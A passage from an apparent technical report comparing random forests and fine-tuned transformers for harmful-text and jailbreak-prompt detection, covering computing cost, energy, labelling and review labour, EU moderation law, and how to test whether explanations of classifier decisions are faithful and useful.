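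Some papers report a throughput that adds no information because it is just the reciprocal of the latency. In the gaming-chat study, for example, DistilBERT has a latency of 100 ms and a throughput of 10 messages per second. A separate test with large batches gives a useful throughput figure. The latency of the slowest 1% of messages matters as well as the average, since a filter that averages 30 ms could still delay some messages by half a second.

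### Why a small model can be slow

Dehghani and colleagues warn that measures of efficiency often contradict one another, so a paper that reports only one can make almost any model look efficient. *Comparative Efficiency Analysis of Lightweight Transformer Models* (2026) gives a clear example in its test on cyberbullying messages.

| Model | Size on disk | Time per message | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
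| ALBERT | 45 MB | 6.15 ms | 0.950 |
| MiniLM | 127 MB | 1.85 ms | 0.900 |
| DistilBERT | 255 MB | 2.71 ms | 0.949 |

ALBERT is the smallest of the three models but also the slowest. It reuses one layer's weights in every layer, which reduces storage but not computation. DistilBERT stores separate weights for each layer but has half as many layers. ALBERT and DistilBERT are equally accurate here, so the choice depends on whether storage or computing time is more limited.

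*The Framework Tax* (2023) points out that counts of arithmetic operations often fail to predict real speed, partly because some operations can run in parallel and others can't. Software also affects speed. Majhi and colleagues' Mamba model took 24 ms per message on a GPU and 1,696 ms on a CPU, where the software fell back on a version that processes the text one step at a time. At their prices, a million messages would cost $6.80 on the GPU and $336 on the CPU.

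### Training time, with and without the search

A common rule of thumb puts the number of operations in fine-tuning at 6 × parameters × tokens. To compute a score, the model does about one multiplication and one addition per weight for each token. Working out how to adjust the weights takes about twice as many operations again. RoBERTa-base has about 85 million weights outside its table of token vectors, which needs only a look-up. For the 27,641 prompts in Majhi and colleagues' training set, at 256 tokens each and with three passes through the data, the estimate is

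6 × 85,000,000 × (27,641 × 256 × 3) ≈ 1.1 × 10¹⁶ operations.

The A100, a data-centre GPU, can do at most 312 trillion operations per second at 16-bit precision. At 30% of that speed, a plausible rate for fine-tuning, one run would take about two minutes. If the GPU rents for $3 an hour, a run would cost about 10 cents, and twenty tuning trials would take about 40 minutes and cost $2. LoRA lowers the number of operations per parameter per token from 6 to about 4, because it doesn't calculate adjustments for the frozen weights.

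These are estimates for fast hardware. Tereshchenko and Hämäläinen took 48.7 minutes to fine-tune DistilBERT, a smaller model, on about 2,600 chat messages using a CPU. At that rate, 27,641 messages would take more than eight hours.

*A thorough benchmark of automatic text classification* (Cunha, Rocha and Gonçalves, 2025) is the best source for times measured on a single machine. The tests ran on a desktop computer with a 12-thread CPU and an RTX 3090, a GPU sold mainly for gaming. The 22 collections are for classifying texts by topic or sentiment rather than harm, but the computing is much the same. The times below are in minutes and cover training and scoring the test set.

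| Collection | Documents | Linear SVM | Random forest | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentences | 10,662 | 0.3 | 1.3 | 5.3 |
| Newsgroup posts | 18,846 | 2.7 | 19 | 22 |
| News articles | 127,600 | 2.7 | 60 | 141 |
| Yelp reviews | 335,018 | 111 | 316 | 300 |
| Medical abstracts | 860,424 | 44 | 436 | 956 |

The forest was four times as fast as RoBERTa on the smallest of these collections but slightly slower on the Yelp reviews. The SVM was much faster than both, and its macro F1 was higher than the forest's on all 22 collections. Cunha and colleagues report that models like RoBERTa take 14 times as long as traditional ones on average, but that figure groups the forest with two much faster linear models.

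The forest was probably slow in large part because Cunha and colleagues had it search 8%, 15% or 30% of the columns at each node. The Yelp data has about 63,000 columns, so that meant at least 5,000 per node. The usual setting is the square root of the total, which would be about 250. A forest with the usual setting should train many times faster, though its accuracy might change.

Including the search for the best settings can also change which model takes longer. Cunha and colleagues tried nine combinations of settings for the forest and four for RoBERTa, but don't say whether the published times include this search. If each time covers one run, the full search on the newsgroup posts would take roughly 174 minutes for the forest and 87 for RoBERTa.

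RoBERTa's times depend just as much on a choice by the researchers, who let it train for up to 20 passes, whereas Dhara and Sheth trained theirs for one. Dehghani and colleagues object to claims that one method does almost as well as another with much less training when nobody has tried training the other for less time. Testers can check whether less training would be enough by recording the transformer's validation score and the elapsed time after each pass. If the score hardly changes after the second pass, the model needed little of the time spent on the other eighteen.

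### When to count pretraining

Fine-tuning is quick only because someone else has already pretrained the model. By the same rule of thumb, pretraining a model of RoBERTa's size on 2 trillion tokens, the number used for ModernBERT, would take about 10²¹ operations, some 94,000 times as many as the fine-tuning run above. A single A100 would need about four months.

Someone choosing between two classifiers can ignore the resources used for pretraining if the pretrained model is free to download, because reusing it requires no further pretraining. A team that pretrains its own model, or continues pretraining an existing one on its own platform's messages, should count all the pretraining it does.

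An estimate of environmental impact is different, because each user is arguably responsible for a share of the pretraining. If 94,000 teams each fine-tuned the model once, each team's share would be as large as its own fine-tuning run. But *Comparing energy consumption and accuracy in text classification inference* (Zschache and Hartwig, 2025) leaves training energy out of its comparison, partly because nobody knows how many users a public model has. The most practical solution is to name the pretrained model and leave its pretraining out of the total. The same rule should apply to a "simple" classifier that takes its input from frozen embeddings or a grammar parser, because those are pretrained too.

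### Storage and memory

A transformer's size on disk is the number of weights times the bytes per weight. RoBERTa-base's 125 million weights take up 500 MB at 32 bits (four bytes) each, and 125 MB at 8 bits. Rounding the weights to 8 bits can change some scores, so a team that plans to run the 8-bit version should measure that version's accuracy.

Training a model takes more memory than running it. The usual method of fine-tuning at 32 bits stores four numbers per weight (the weight, its gradient and two running averages), which comes to 2 GB for RoBERTa-base before counting the intermediate results for each batch. LoRA avoids most of this by training only small added matrices. It also saves disk space when a team enforces several policies, because the classifiers can share one copy of the original model. With the settings that Majhi and colleagues used for DeBERTa, the matrices for each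 classifier contain about 440,000 numbers, or less than 2 MB.

A forest's size is

trees × nodes per tree × bytes per node.

In scikit-learn, a node takes roughly 80 bytes when there are two classes. At that rate, Aityan and colleagues' 100 trees have about 1,300 nodes each. But unless someone limits their depth, trees keep growing as the training set grows, because each one splits until its final groups contain a single class. Suppose that a tree ends up with one final group for every ten training messages. A tree has about twice as many nodes as final groups, so for 300 trees, the number Majhi and colleagues used, the estimates are:

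| Training messages | Nodes per tree | Size of forest |
|---|---|---|
| 27,641 (jailbreaks) | 5,500 | 130 MB |
| 549,438 (hate speech) | 110,000 | 2.6 GB |
| Any number, depth limited to 12 | at most 8,191 | at most 200 MB |

The hate-speech forest would be five times the size of RoBERTa. This estimate assumes one final group per ten messages, which is a guess, and noisy labels would lead to more groups and a larger forest. Limiting the depth of the trees keeps the forest smaller but may lower accuracy, so a paper should report the size and F1 of the same forest.

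Majhi and colleagues list about 80 MB of memory for their SVM and 120 MB for LightGBM, but give no figure for the forest. An SVM with 20,000 columns has 20,000 weights, which would fit in 160 kilobytes. Nearly all of the 80 MB must therefore be the vocabulary and supporting software, so a file size that leaves those out understates the memory the classifier needs to run.

### The price of a million messages

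To estimate the running cost, Majhi and colleagues multiplied each model's latency by the hourly rent of a machine from Amazon's cloud service:

price per million = hourly rent × latency in seconds × 1,000,000 / 3,600.

The cost estimates use December 2025 prices of $0.202 an hour for a small machine without a GPU and $1.006 an hour for one with a GPU. The forest has no published price, but the formula can be used to calculate one.

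| Model | Hardware | Latency | Published price | Recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVM (words) | CPU | 3.4 ms | $0.17 | $0.19 |
| LightGBM | CPU | 49.4 ms | $2.77 | $2.77 |
| Random forest | CPU | 67.2 ms | none | $3.77 |
| DeBERTa, LoRA | GPU | 27.5 ms | $7.68 | $7.68 |
| Gemma, LoRA | GPU | 48.5 ms | $13.54 | $13.54 |

The paper's price formula uses latency in milliseconds but divides by 3,600 instead of 3.6, so it gives prices 1,000 times too low. The published prices don't have this error, although the SVM's should be $0.19. With that correction, DeBERTa costs 40 times as much as the SVM, not 45 times as Majhi and colleagues report, but only twice as much as the forest.

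The forest's 67 ms is probably mostly software overhead. An SVM with the same 20,000 columns takes 5.3 ms, including feature extraction, which leaves about 62 ms for the forest's 300 trees. Following one path down a tree takes only microseconds, but calling 300 separate trees from Python takes much longer, and the program repeats those calls for every message unless it scores messages in batches.

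Majhi and colleagues based their prices on the rent of machines they didn't run the models on, so the prices are less reliable than they look. They timed the simple models on a server with 32 processor cores but priced them on a machine with four virtual cores. If LightGBM used all 32 cores, it could take up to eight times as long on the cheaper machine, and a million messages could cost about $22. If it used only one core, the cheaper machine could score up to four messages at once, and the price could fall to about 70 cents. They timed the transformers on an A100 but priced them on a machine with a slower GPU. Each model's GPU latency is also identical to the microsecond for hate speech, toxicity and personal data, which suggests that they measured each model once and reused the result, even though message lengths differ between tasks.

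Scoring one message at a time makes the transformers look especially expensive. A single short message leaves most of a GPU idle, so scoring several together takes little extra time. If a batch of 32 took DeBERTa twice as long as one message, its price would drop to 48 cents per million messages, below the forest's $3.77. Batching would also help the forest, so a fair comparison has to use each model's best batch size.

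The formula also assumes that the machine is never idle. A small service might receive a million messages a month, which would keep DeBERTa busy for less than eight hours. If the machine has to be available all month, the rent is about $734 with a GPU and $147 without one. The SVM and the forest then cost the same, and DeBERTa costs five times as much. Majhi and colleagues mention two ways to pay less. Amazon discounts its spare machines by 60% to 90% but can take them back at short notice. A service shared with other customers spreads the cost of the GPU but typically adds 30 to 90 ms of network delay.

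These prices exclude training because Majhi and colleagues limited their study to running the models. By the estimate above, that omission hardly matters for a model trained once. Dehghani and colleagues cite estimates from Nvidia and Amazon that running models accounts for 80% to 90% of machine-learning workloads. The omission could matter for a team that repeats a large tuning search every week to keep up with new slang.

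### Prices for moderating game chat

Tereshchenko and Hämäläinen compared several ways of detecting toxic messages in the chat of Dota 2, an online game.

| Model | Accuracy | Latency | Price per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVM on frozen embeddings | 80.8% | 35 ms | $0.50 |
| Logistic regression on frozen embeddings | 78.6% | 161 ms | $2.20 |
| DistilBERT, fine-tuned | 94.3% | 100 ms | $5 |
| GPT-3.5, prompted | 79.0% | 713 ms | $1,400 |
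| GPT-4, prompted | 91.0% | 1,100 ms | $1,400 |

They conclude that DistilBERT offers the best balance of accuracy and cost. The conclusion is plausible, but the comparison favours DistilBERT. They trained it on Dota 2 chat but trained the SVM and logistic regression on comments from Wikipedia talk pages, so those two models were tested on a different kind of text from their training data.

The reported latencies and prices also have problems. The SVM and the logistic regression each compute one weighted sum of the same 768 embedding values, so their latencies should be almost equal. One is more than four times the other, which suggests that something else affected the timing. The prices also imply different hourly rents, about 5 cents for the SVM and 18 cents for DistilBERT. At the same rent, DistilBERT would cost about three times as much as the SVM instead of ten. Even that gap is hard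 to interpret, because the SVM's embeddings come from Sentence-BERT, which is also a transformer.

The $1,400 figure for the GPT models is also doubtful, because OpenAI charged many times more per token for GPT-4 than for GPT-3.5. Both models are now old, and anyone considering a prompted model should calculate its cost from current rates and the length of the prompt. A long written policy sent with every message can easily cost more to process than the message.

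### Energy

Zschache and Hartwig measured the electricity that models use while classifying text. They trained logistic regression and XGBoost on about 200 examples per task and prompted large language models without any training examples. When sorting 200 news items by topic, the best linear model got 83% right and used 0.0021 watt-hours (Wh). Llama 3.1 70B got 88% right and used 34.15 Wh, about 16,000 times as much. At that rate, classifying a million items would use 0.01 kilowatt-hours (kWh) with the linear model and 171 kWh with Llama.

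The figure for the linear model is very rough, because the measuring software recorded power only every 15 seconds and estimated the CPU's share from its maximum rated power. Zschache and Hartwig say this method probably overstates the simple models' energy use. Even if the figure were wrong by a factor of ten, the linear model would still have used far less energy.

Large language models also differ a lot in how much energy they use. In *When Hate Meets Facts* (2026), small models used an average of 0.012 kWh to label 521 messages for hate speech, or about 23 kWh per million messages. Medium-sized models averaged 0.096 kWh, or about 184 kWh per million. Two medium-sized Mixtral models used more than the large models. Olmo2, with 7 billion parameters, had the highest F1, 0.776, and used only 0.008 kWh, though its prompts included human labels showing which messages contained claims worth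 fact-checking.

None of these measurements covers a fine-tuned encoder such as RoBERTa, but Zschache and Hartwig's results allow a rough estimate. They found that energy rises almost in proportion to running time on a given machine. On their fastest system, which used H100 GPUs, it was approximately

energy in Wh = (0.1 + 0.09 × number of GPUs) × seconds.

DeBERTa takes 27.5 ms per message, so scoring a million messages on one GPU would take 27,500 seconds and use about 5 kWh, which would cost $1 at 20 cents per kWh. The forest takes 67.2 ms per message and would use nearly 7 kWh, even without a GPU, because the formula includes the power of a whole server scoring one message at a time. The forest would use much less on a small machine or in batches, but when it occupies a large server, it doesn't necessarily use less energy than a transformer.

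Time is a good proxy for energy use only when the hardware stays the same. Zschache and Hartwig found that adding GPUs made the language models faster without reducing their energy use. Older GPUs were also more efficient than the H100 when a model produced only a short label.

### Labour

Paying people to label messages can easily cost more than computing. If two people each label 27,641 messages at 30 seconds per label, the work takes about 460 hours and costs about $9,200 at $20 an hour, compared with $2 of computing for twenty fine-tuning trials. Both kinds of classifier need these labels, so this cost affects the choice between them only if one needs fewer.

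Only the forest has the added cost of designing features by hand, which comes to $4,000 if the work takes 80 hours at $50 an hour. At the prices above, the forest saves $3.91 per million messages compared with DeBERTa, so it would have to score about a billion messages to recover that cost. A forest on TF-IDF weights avoids the cost but is harder to interpret.

Reviewing flagged prompts may be the largest cost. At the error rates that Hawkins and colleagues found, reviewing the extra trees classifier's flags would take about 125 more hours per million prompts than reviewing BERT's. At $20 an hour, that is $2,500, over 300 times the price of running DeBERTa on a million prompts. A cheaper classifier saves money overall only if its extra errors create very little work, or if nobody reviews the flags.

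### A table to fill in

Readers can use the table below to report the training time, storage and running cost of the two kinds of classifier. Both columns should describe the exact versions that produced the accuracy results, including any depth limit or rounding of weights.

| What to report | How to measure it | Random forest | Fine-tuned transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware and software | Processor, number of cores used, GPU, library versions | | |
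| Training time, one run | Final settings, including feature extraction | | |
| Training time, full search | All trials, with their number | | |
| Pretrained parts | Names of all downloaded models, including parsers and embeddings; time for any pretraining of your own | | |
| Size on disk | Model, vocabulary and any helper models | | |
| Peak memory | Separately for training and running | | |
| Latency | One message at a time, from raw text to score; median and slowest 1% | | |
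| Throughput | Messages per second at the best batch size | | |
| Energy per million messages | Measured on the machine that will run the model | | |
| Price per million messages | Rent of that same machine at the expected traffic, including idle time | | |
| Labelling | Hours, number of messages and labels per message | | |
| Feature design and upkeep | Hours before launch and per month afterwards | | |
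| Review of flags | Hours per million messages at the chosen threshold | | |

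## Deciding what an explanation must do and testing whether it does it

Reviewing flagged text can cost more than running the classifier, so an explanation that helped reviewers decide faster or better would be valuable. Researchers seldom check whether explanations do this. In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) found that 128 of 18,254 papers on explainable AI, or 0.7%, tested explanations on people. Their search relied on words in titles and abstracts, so it probably missed some tests, but even ten times as many would be only 7%. Some researchers justified skipping the test by saying their model was explainable by design, which people often assume about random forests too.

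### Who needs the explanation

A moderator checking a flag has to decide quickly whether the message breaks the policy. Highlighted words can help in a long comment with one offending sentence, but probably not in a ten-word message that the moderator will read anyway. The moderator most needs help noticing when the classifier is wrong.

When a site removes a post, the author needs to know which rule the post broke and how to appeal. Telling them that the phrase "go back" added 0.2 to a score does not provide this information.

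An engineer wants to find the faulty cues a classifier relies on, such as any mention of gay people or the vocabulary of one training collection. The explanations can be technical, and the engineer can pool them over thousands of messages. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) cites a survey which found that explanations were often used only for internal troubleshooting and not shown to users.

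An auditor wants to know whether the classifier follows the policy and treats groups equally. Islam and Surdeanu (2026) note in *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* that auditors may need to examine why a system blocked a particular prompt. But a plausible reason for each flag is weak evidence that the classifier treats groups equally. The auditor can measure that directly by comparing error rates between groups.

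### What EU law requires

For the author of a removed post, EU law sets a minimum. Article 17 of the Digital Services Act, in the text published by the Council of the EU (2022), applies to services that store users' content. When such a service removes or demotes a post, suspends an account or stops payments because content is illegal or breaks its terms, it must give the user a "clear and specific statement of reasons". The statement has to include:

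- the restriction and, where relevant, how long and where it applies
- the facts and circumstances behind the decision
- the law or contract term in question, and why the content conflicts with it
- any use of automated means to detect the content or make the decision
- the ways to appeal.

The duty doesn't apply to deceptive bulk advertising, or when the service has no contact details for the user.

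A statement for the running example might read: "We removed your comment because telling someone to go back where they came from breaks our rule against harassment based on origin. Software detected the comment and a moderator made the decision. You can appeal for six months." A site could write the same statement whether it used a random forest or RoBERTa. Article 17 doesn't mention interpretable models, scores or lists of influential words. Lawyers might argue about how much a service must disclose as "facts and circumstances" when no person took part in the decision, but its text doesn't require an account of the classifier's calculations.

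Under the article, a single "harmful" score is not enough on its own, because someone still has to name the rule and explain why the message breaks it. A classifier that scores each category of harm separately can suggest the rule, but the explanation has to come from elsewhere, such as a moderator or a language model given the policy as input.

Article 15 requires evidence about the system as a whole. Services must report yearly on indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated moderation, so they need test results of the kind described in earlier sections. Under Article 20, online platforms must have qualified staff supervise decisions on complaints, and can't leave these decisions entirely to software. Small companies are generally exempt from both duties, but not from Article 17.

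### What "interpretable" can mean

*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) distinguishes several properties that people call interpretability. A model is *simulatable* if a person can work through the whole calculation in a reasonable time. It is *decomposable* if every input, parameter and step has an intuitive meaning. Lipton also considers whether the training procedure is well understood, for example whether it always reaches the same solution. A *post-hoc explanation*, by contrast, comes from a separate method applied afterwards and may not describe how the model works.

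The two-question tree from the first section, which checks for violent verbs and then for "you", is both simulatable and decomposable. The 100-tree forest by Aityan and colleagues has roughly 1,300 nodes per tree, so scoring one text by hand would take more than 900 comparisons even if the trees were well balanced. Nobody could hold all of those in mind, so the forest isn't simulatable, though it might be decomposable if each comparison makes sense on its own. If the inputs are frozen embeddings, the individual comparisons don't make sense, and the forest isn't decomposable either.

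Lipton concludes that no type of model is interpretable by nature and a deep decision tree can be less transparent than a compact neural network. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) applies this by limiting the depth of its decision trees to keep them simulatable. The limit may reduce accuracy, so a paper that calls its tree interpretable should report the accuracy of the depth-limited tree.

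Parts with clear names can still mislead. In Lipton's example, a linear model of flu risk can give vaccination a positive or negative weight depending on whether the model also includes age. Zhang, Martinelli and John (2025) describe a related problem in *Challenges in interpretability of additive models*. When a model adds up a separate curve for each feature, different sets of curves can give the same predictions. For example, if the numbers of insults and swear words always rose together in the training data, a model could attribute the harm to either and be equally accurate. Zhang and colleagues urge restraint in calling such models interpretable.

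### Rudin's argument and the replies

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that decisions about bail, parole or medical treatment should rest on models simple enough to need no separate explanation. She objects to post-hoc explanations mainly because they can't be completely faithful to the original model. If one were, it would be equivalent to the model and could replace it. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong the other 10%, and the user can't tell which cases those are. Even when the two agree, the explanation may use different features from the model. For example, a rule based on race could approximate a model that predicts rearrest using only age and criminal record, because all three are correlated.

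Rudin also argues that simple models make it easier to account for outside information. The bail-risk tool COMPAS leaves out the seriousness of the current crime, and a judge who doesn't know this can't adjust for it properly. Similarly, a moderator with a short scoring sheet can see that it doesn't include whether two people are friends, and can then check the thread.

Rudin calls the supposed trade-off between simplicity and accuracy a myth for structured data with meaningful features. In her example, three rules based on age, sex and past offences predicted rearrest about as well as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. In a project on electrical failures in New York, the algorithms differed in accuracy by at most 1% on a fixed data set. Interpretable results helped the team find errors in the data, and correcting these improved accuracy much more.

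Raw text doesn't meet Rudin's condition, and a simple model can lose a lot of accuracy on it. Majhi and colleagues' hundred-phrase regression did far worse than their transformers on hate speech. Even 100 weights are too many to take in at once, since Rudin suggests that people can handle about seven items. Her argument doesn't support the random forest either, because she groups forests with deep neural networks as complex classifiers and contrasts them with logistic regression and short lists of rules.

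Her answer to the worry about manipulation is also less convincing for moderation. She argues that if people can game a transparent model, it was probably measuring the wrong thing, and that a good credit score should improve only when someone's creditworthiness does. But a message can avoid every word on a published list of insults and still be just as hateful. A site might therefore show its rules to auditors but not to the public.

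Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2025), in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, accept that post-hoc explanations are approximations but argue that they can still be useful. Doctors' own explanations often don't match the process that led to their judgements, and scientists learn from idealised models that are literally false. The three judge an explanation by whether it helps someone predict the system's output or notice its mistakes. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) takes a similar view, but calls for systematic validation before anyone relies on these explanations.

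This disagreement has practical consequences only if an interpretable model is about as accurate as the alternative. In that case, Rudin proposes banning black boxes from some high-stakes decisions. A weaker proposal would require sellers of black boxes to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. This weaker rule is a sensible standard for anyone buying or publishing a harmful-text classifier, because the comparison shows how much accuracy the complex model adds.

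### Removing the cited words

An explanation is faithful if it reflects what the model actually used. Two common tests check this by editing the message. *Comprehensiveness* is the drop in score when the tester removes the words cited in the explanation, and should be large. *Sufficiency* is the drop when the tester keeps only those words, and should be small. If f is the model's score for the class under explanation, x the message and e the cited words, then

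comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x without e)

sufficiency = f(x) − f(e alone).

Suppose a classifier gives "Nobody wants you here, go back where you came from" a score of 0.90. This score and the others below are invented.

| Cited words | Score without them | Comprehensiveness | Score with only them | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "go back" | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| "go back where you came from" | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
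| "here" and "from", chosen at random | 0.88 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.84 |

The six-word explanation has good sufficiency because those words alone nearly reproduce the score. Its comprehensiveness is moderate because "Nobody wants you here" is also hostile and keeps the score at 0.55, so the explanation is incomplete but not wrong. Citing all ten words would give a perfect sufficiency of 0 and explain nothing, so testers should compare explanations of equal length. Removing "go back" lowers the score ten times as much as removing two random words, which serve as a baseline.

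The main objection to testing an explanation by removing words is that the edited text is unlike real text. Few people would write "Nobody wants you here, where you came from", so a transformer's score for it may reflect the broken grammar as well as the missing words. A classifier that uses single-word TF-IDF weights is less affected, because it ignores grammar and has no feature for a marker that replaces a removed word. The test can therefore be more reliable for this classifier than for the transformer.

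Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2023), in *Faithful and Robust Local Interpretability for Textual Predictions*, discuss ways to make the edits more natural. Using BERT to fill the gaps made one explanation method ten times slower with no significant benefit, and the sentences often still made no sense. They also tried replacing words with others of the same grammatical type. Researchers can also write natural edits by hand, as for the minimal pairs described earlier, but this is practical only for a small test set.

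An explanation of a model with hand-built features is better tested by changing a cited feature directly, for example by setting the count of "you" to a typical value, than by deleting words. In the five-feature table from the first section, deleting "go back" changes only the word count and, very slightly, the share of capitals. Changing a feature directly, like deleting words, can create combinations that no real message has.

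An explanation can agree with human judgement without being faithful to how the classifier made its decision. Islam and Surdeanu trained a transformer to classify prompts and mark the words that justify each decision, using word labels written by GPT-4o-mini. Matching those labels shows that the marked words look reasonable, but not that the classifier relied on them, so a separate faithfulness test is necessary. They report that their explanations passed one.

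### The same explainers on three models

It is hard to find out which classifier is more explainable by applying the same explanation method to each, as an experiment by Lopardo and colleagues shows. They explained predictions on a set of tweets in which hate speech means racist or sexist sentiment, according to TensorFlow's *tweets hate speech detection*. They used four methods. LIME fits a small linear model to scores for altered copies of a message, and SHAP divides a prediction among the message's words. Anchors looks for a few words that are enough to fix the prediction. Their own method, FRED, looks for the smallest set of words whose removal clearly lowers the score. The table gives the average comprehensiveness on up to 100 tweets per model.

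| Explainer | Decision tree | Random forest | DistilBERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.99 | 0.39 | 0.02 |
| SHAP | 0.97 | 0.38 | 0.01 |
| Anchors | 0.85 | 0.28 | 0.01 |
| FRED (blanking words) | 0.95 | 0.39 | 0.02 |

The three models' scores respond differently when words are removed, so the sizes of the drops don't by themselves show that explanations work well for trees, moderately for forests and not at all for transformers. A fully grown tree usually returns 0 or 1, so removing one decisive word can change its score by a full point. In a forest, removing a word affects only the trees that check for it, so a faithful explanation should produce a smaller drop.

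The DistilBERT column can't be used to judge fine-tuned transformers, because Lopardo and colleagues didn't fine-tune the model. It got about half the answers right on their three sentiment collections, which is no better than guessing. Its 93% accuracy on the tweets could come from giving nearly all of them the more common label. Its score hardly changed whichever words they removed. That gave it a nearly perfect sufficiency of about 0, as it would for any model whose output doesn't depend on its input.

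Their restaurant reviews provide a better comparison. For these, they used a RoBERTa model already trained to detect sentiment, which classified 97% of the reviews correctly, against 75% for the forest. The choice of explainer hardly affected comprehensiveness for the forest (0.162 with LIME and 0.157 with SHAP). It made a large difference for RoBERTa, where LIME reached 0.53 and SHAP only 0.32 with explanations of the same length.

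These are 2023 results on small samples, and newer models may behave differently. They still show that such a comparison is useful for choosing an explainer for a given model. Comparing the models themselves would require training both on the same messages and measuring each drop against the drop from removing random words. Even that would test only how well short lists of words account for each model's scores, not whether anyone finds the lists useful.

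### Tests on people

One way to test an explanation's usefulness is to measure whether it helps people predict the model's output. The tester shows participants some messages with the model's decisions, gives half the participants explanations too, and then asks everyone to predict the decisions on new messages without explanations. In a counterfactual version, participants see a message and its score and predict how an edit to the message would affect the score. *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) notes that no standard protocol exists, so papers need to describe their procedure in full.

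*Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) ran both versions with five explanation methods, on text and on tables of data. Only two methods clearly helped. LIME helped on tables but not on text, and a method based on comparison with typical examples helped in the counterfactual test. Participants' ratings of the explanations didn't predict which ones helped. That is a problem because, as Suh and colleagues found, many studies evaluate a method simply by asking people whether it is explainable.

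More importantly, an explanation should help moderators catch more of the classifier's errors. The evidence Hatherley and colleagues collected on this is mixed. In one study, radiologists looking for lung lesions were 4.7 percentage points more accurate when the system highlighted the areas that had influenced it, and they became better at overruling its mistakes. In other studies, explanations made people more likely to accept whatever the system suggested, or made people and the system perform worse together. None of these studies was about moderation, so a moderation team has to run its own test.

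Suppose moderators review 100 flags, 40 of them wrong. These counts are invented:

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong flags overturned (of 40) | 28 | 22 |
| Right flags upheld (of 60) | 50 | 56 |
| Correct decisions | 78 | 78 |

Moderators made the same number of correct decisions with and without explanations, but the explanations led them to agree with the classifier on 74 flags instead of 62. They left more innocent messages hidden and wrongly cleared fewer harmful ones. A tester who reported only overall accuracy would miss this. The test should also include harmful messages that the classifier didn't flag, since explanations for low scores might wrongly reassure people.

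A third group of moderators should see randomly highlighted words. Hatherley and colleagues cite a study in which explanations with no real content produced about as much trust as genuine ones, so any highlighting might change how people decide. If moderators who see genuine explanations catch no more errors than those who see random highlights, the explanations aren't helping them find errors.

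## What a random forest shows about its decisions

A full-sized random forest is too large for a person to read, but software can calculate exactly how much each feature added to a message's score. This calculation is useful if the reader understands the features. With a few dozen hand-built features, it can show an engineer why the forest flagged a harmless message and help them fix the fault. It is much less helpful when the features are thousands of word weights, and in that case a simpler model is often about as accurate.

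### Readable inputs, unreadable trees

A tree with two questions takes a moment to read. By the storage estimate given earlier, a forest of 300 trees trained on 27,641 prompts has about 1.65 million nodes, which would take 19 days to read at one node per second. Haddouchi and Berrado (2024) reviewed 59 papers on interpreting random forests in *A survey and taxonomy of methods interpreting random forest models*. They consider the way a forest is built easy to follow, but note that people treat the finished forest as a black box because it has so many deep trees.

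The inputs to a random forest can still be easy to check. If the forest uses 30 hand-built features, a moderator can check counts such as "insults: 2, violent verbs: 1, second-person words: 1" against the message. If it uses 20,000 TF-IDF weights, nearly all of them are zero for a ten-word message. Most of the branches the message follows are therefore those for absent words, and much of the explanation consists of tiny contributions from words the message doesn't contain.

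A name alone doesn't make a feature meaningful. Babaeianjelodar, Prudhvi and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretable and High-Performance Hate and Offensive Speech Detection*, trained XGBoost on tweets, using features such as sentiment, hashtags, punctuation and parts of speech. For one hateful tweet, the explanation listed a feature for nouns among the reasons for the label. A moderator can't do anything with the information that nouns made a tweet more hateful. The least readable features may also have been the most useful, since adding TF-IDF weights for parts of speech raised the F1 for hate from 0.75 to 0.87, the largest gain from any group. (The paper is inconsistent here, and its abstract gives 0.75 for the finished model.)

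### Ranking the features

Most random forest software can rank features by *impurity importance*. Each split lowers the average impurity of the groups, and the software attributes that reduction to the feature used for the split. It weights each reduction by the share of messages that reached the node, then adds up each feature's reductions over all the trees. In the ten-message example from the first section, the reduction attributed to the violent verb is 0.48 − 0.317 = 0.163.

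Impurity importance favours features with many possible values. *Bias in random forest variable importance measures* (Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues, 2007) simulated 120 cases with five features, one continuous and the others with 2, 4, 10 and 20 categories. None of the features was related to the outcome, yet the continuous one and those with many categories ranked as the most important. The program tries every cut-off and keeps the best, so a feature with more cut-offs has more chances to look useful by luck. In a second simulation, only the two-category feature was informative, and impurity importance still failed to pick it out.

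Gini importance, which ranks the features a random forest uses, is biased toward features with many possible values. In a harmful-text classifier, the share of capital letters can take hundreds of values, while "contains a slur" takes two, so capitals could rank above slurs without being more useful. Nembrini, König and Wright (2018), in *The revival of the Gini importance?*, offer a corrected version that removes this bias and is almost as fast to compute.

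*Permutation importance* is how much accuracy drops when the tester shuffles one feature's values among the messages. In simulations by Strobl and colleagues, only one of five features was informative. The useless features had an average importance close to zero, but the results for those with many categories varied a lot from run to run. When the outcome had a probability of 30% in one category of the informative feature and 70% in the other, that feature ranked first in 93% of runs. With probabilities of 45% and 55%, it ranked first in only 19%, no better than picking a feature at random. Strobl and colleagues advise repeating the calculation with several random seeds before interpreting the results.

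Correlated features can each look unimportant even when the forest relies on them. Suppose insults and swear words nearly always appear together. Shuffling the insult count hardly lowers accuracy, because the forest still has the swear-word count, and vice versa. Removing both counts, however, would make the classifier much less accurate.

A useless feature can also score as important because it correlates with a useful one. Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues (2008), in *Conditional variable importance for random forests*, found that permutation importance favours correlated features, because trees tend to split on them and because shuffling a feature also breaks its links with the other features. They propose a conditional version that shuffles a feature only among cases with similar values on the features correlated with it. Researchers disagree about how general the effect is, and *The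 behaviour of random forest permutation-based variable importance measures under predictor correlation* cites a study in which forests favoured uncorrelated features. A simple precaution is to shuffle correlated features together and report one importance for the group.

### A false alarm traced through two trees

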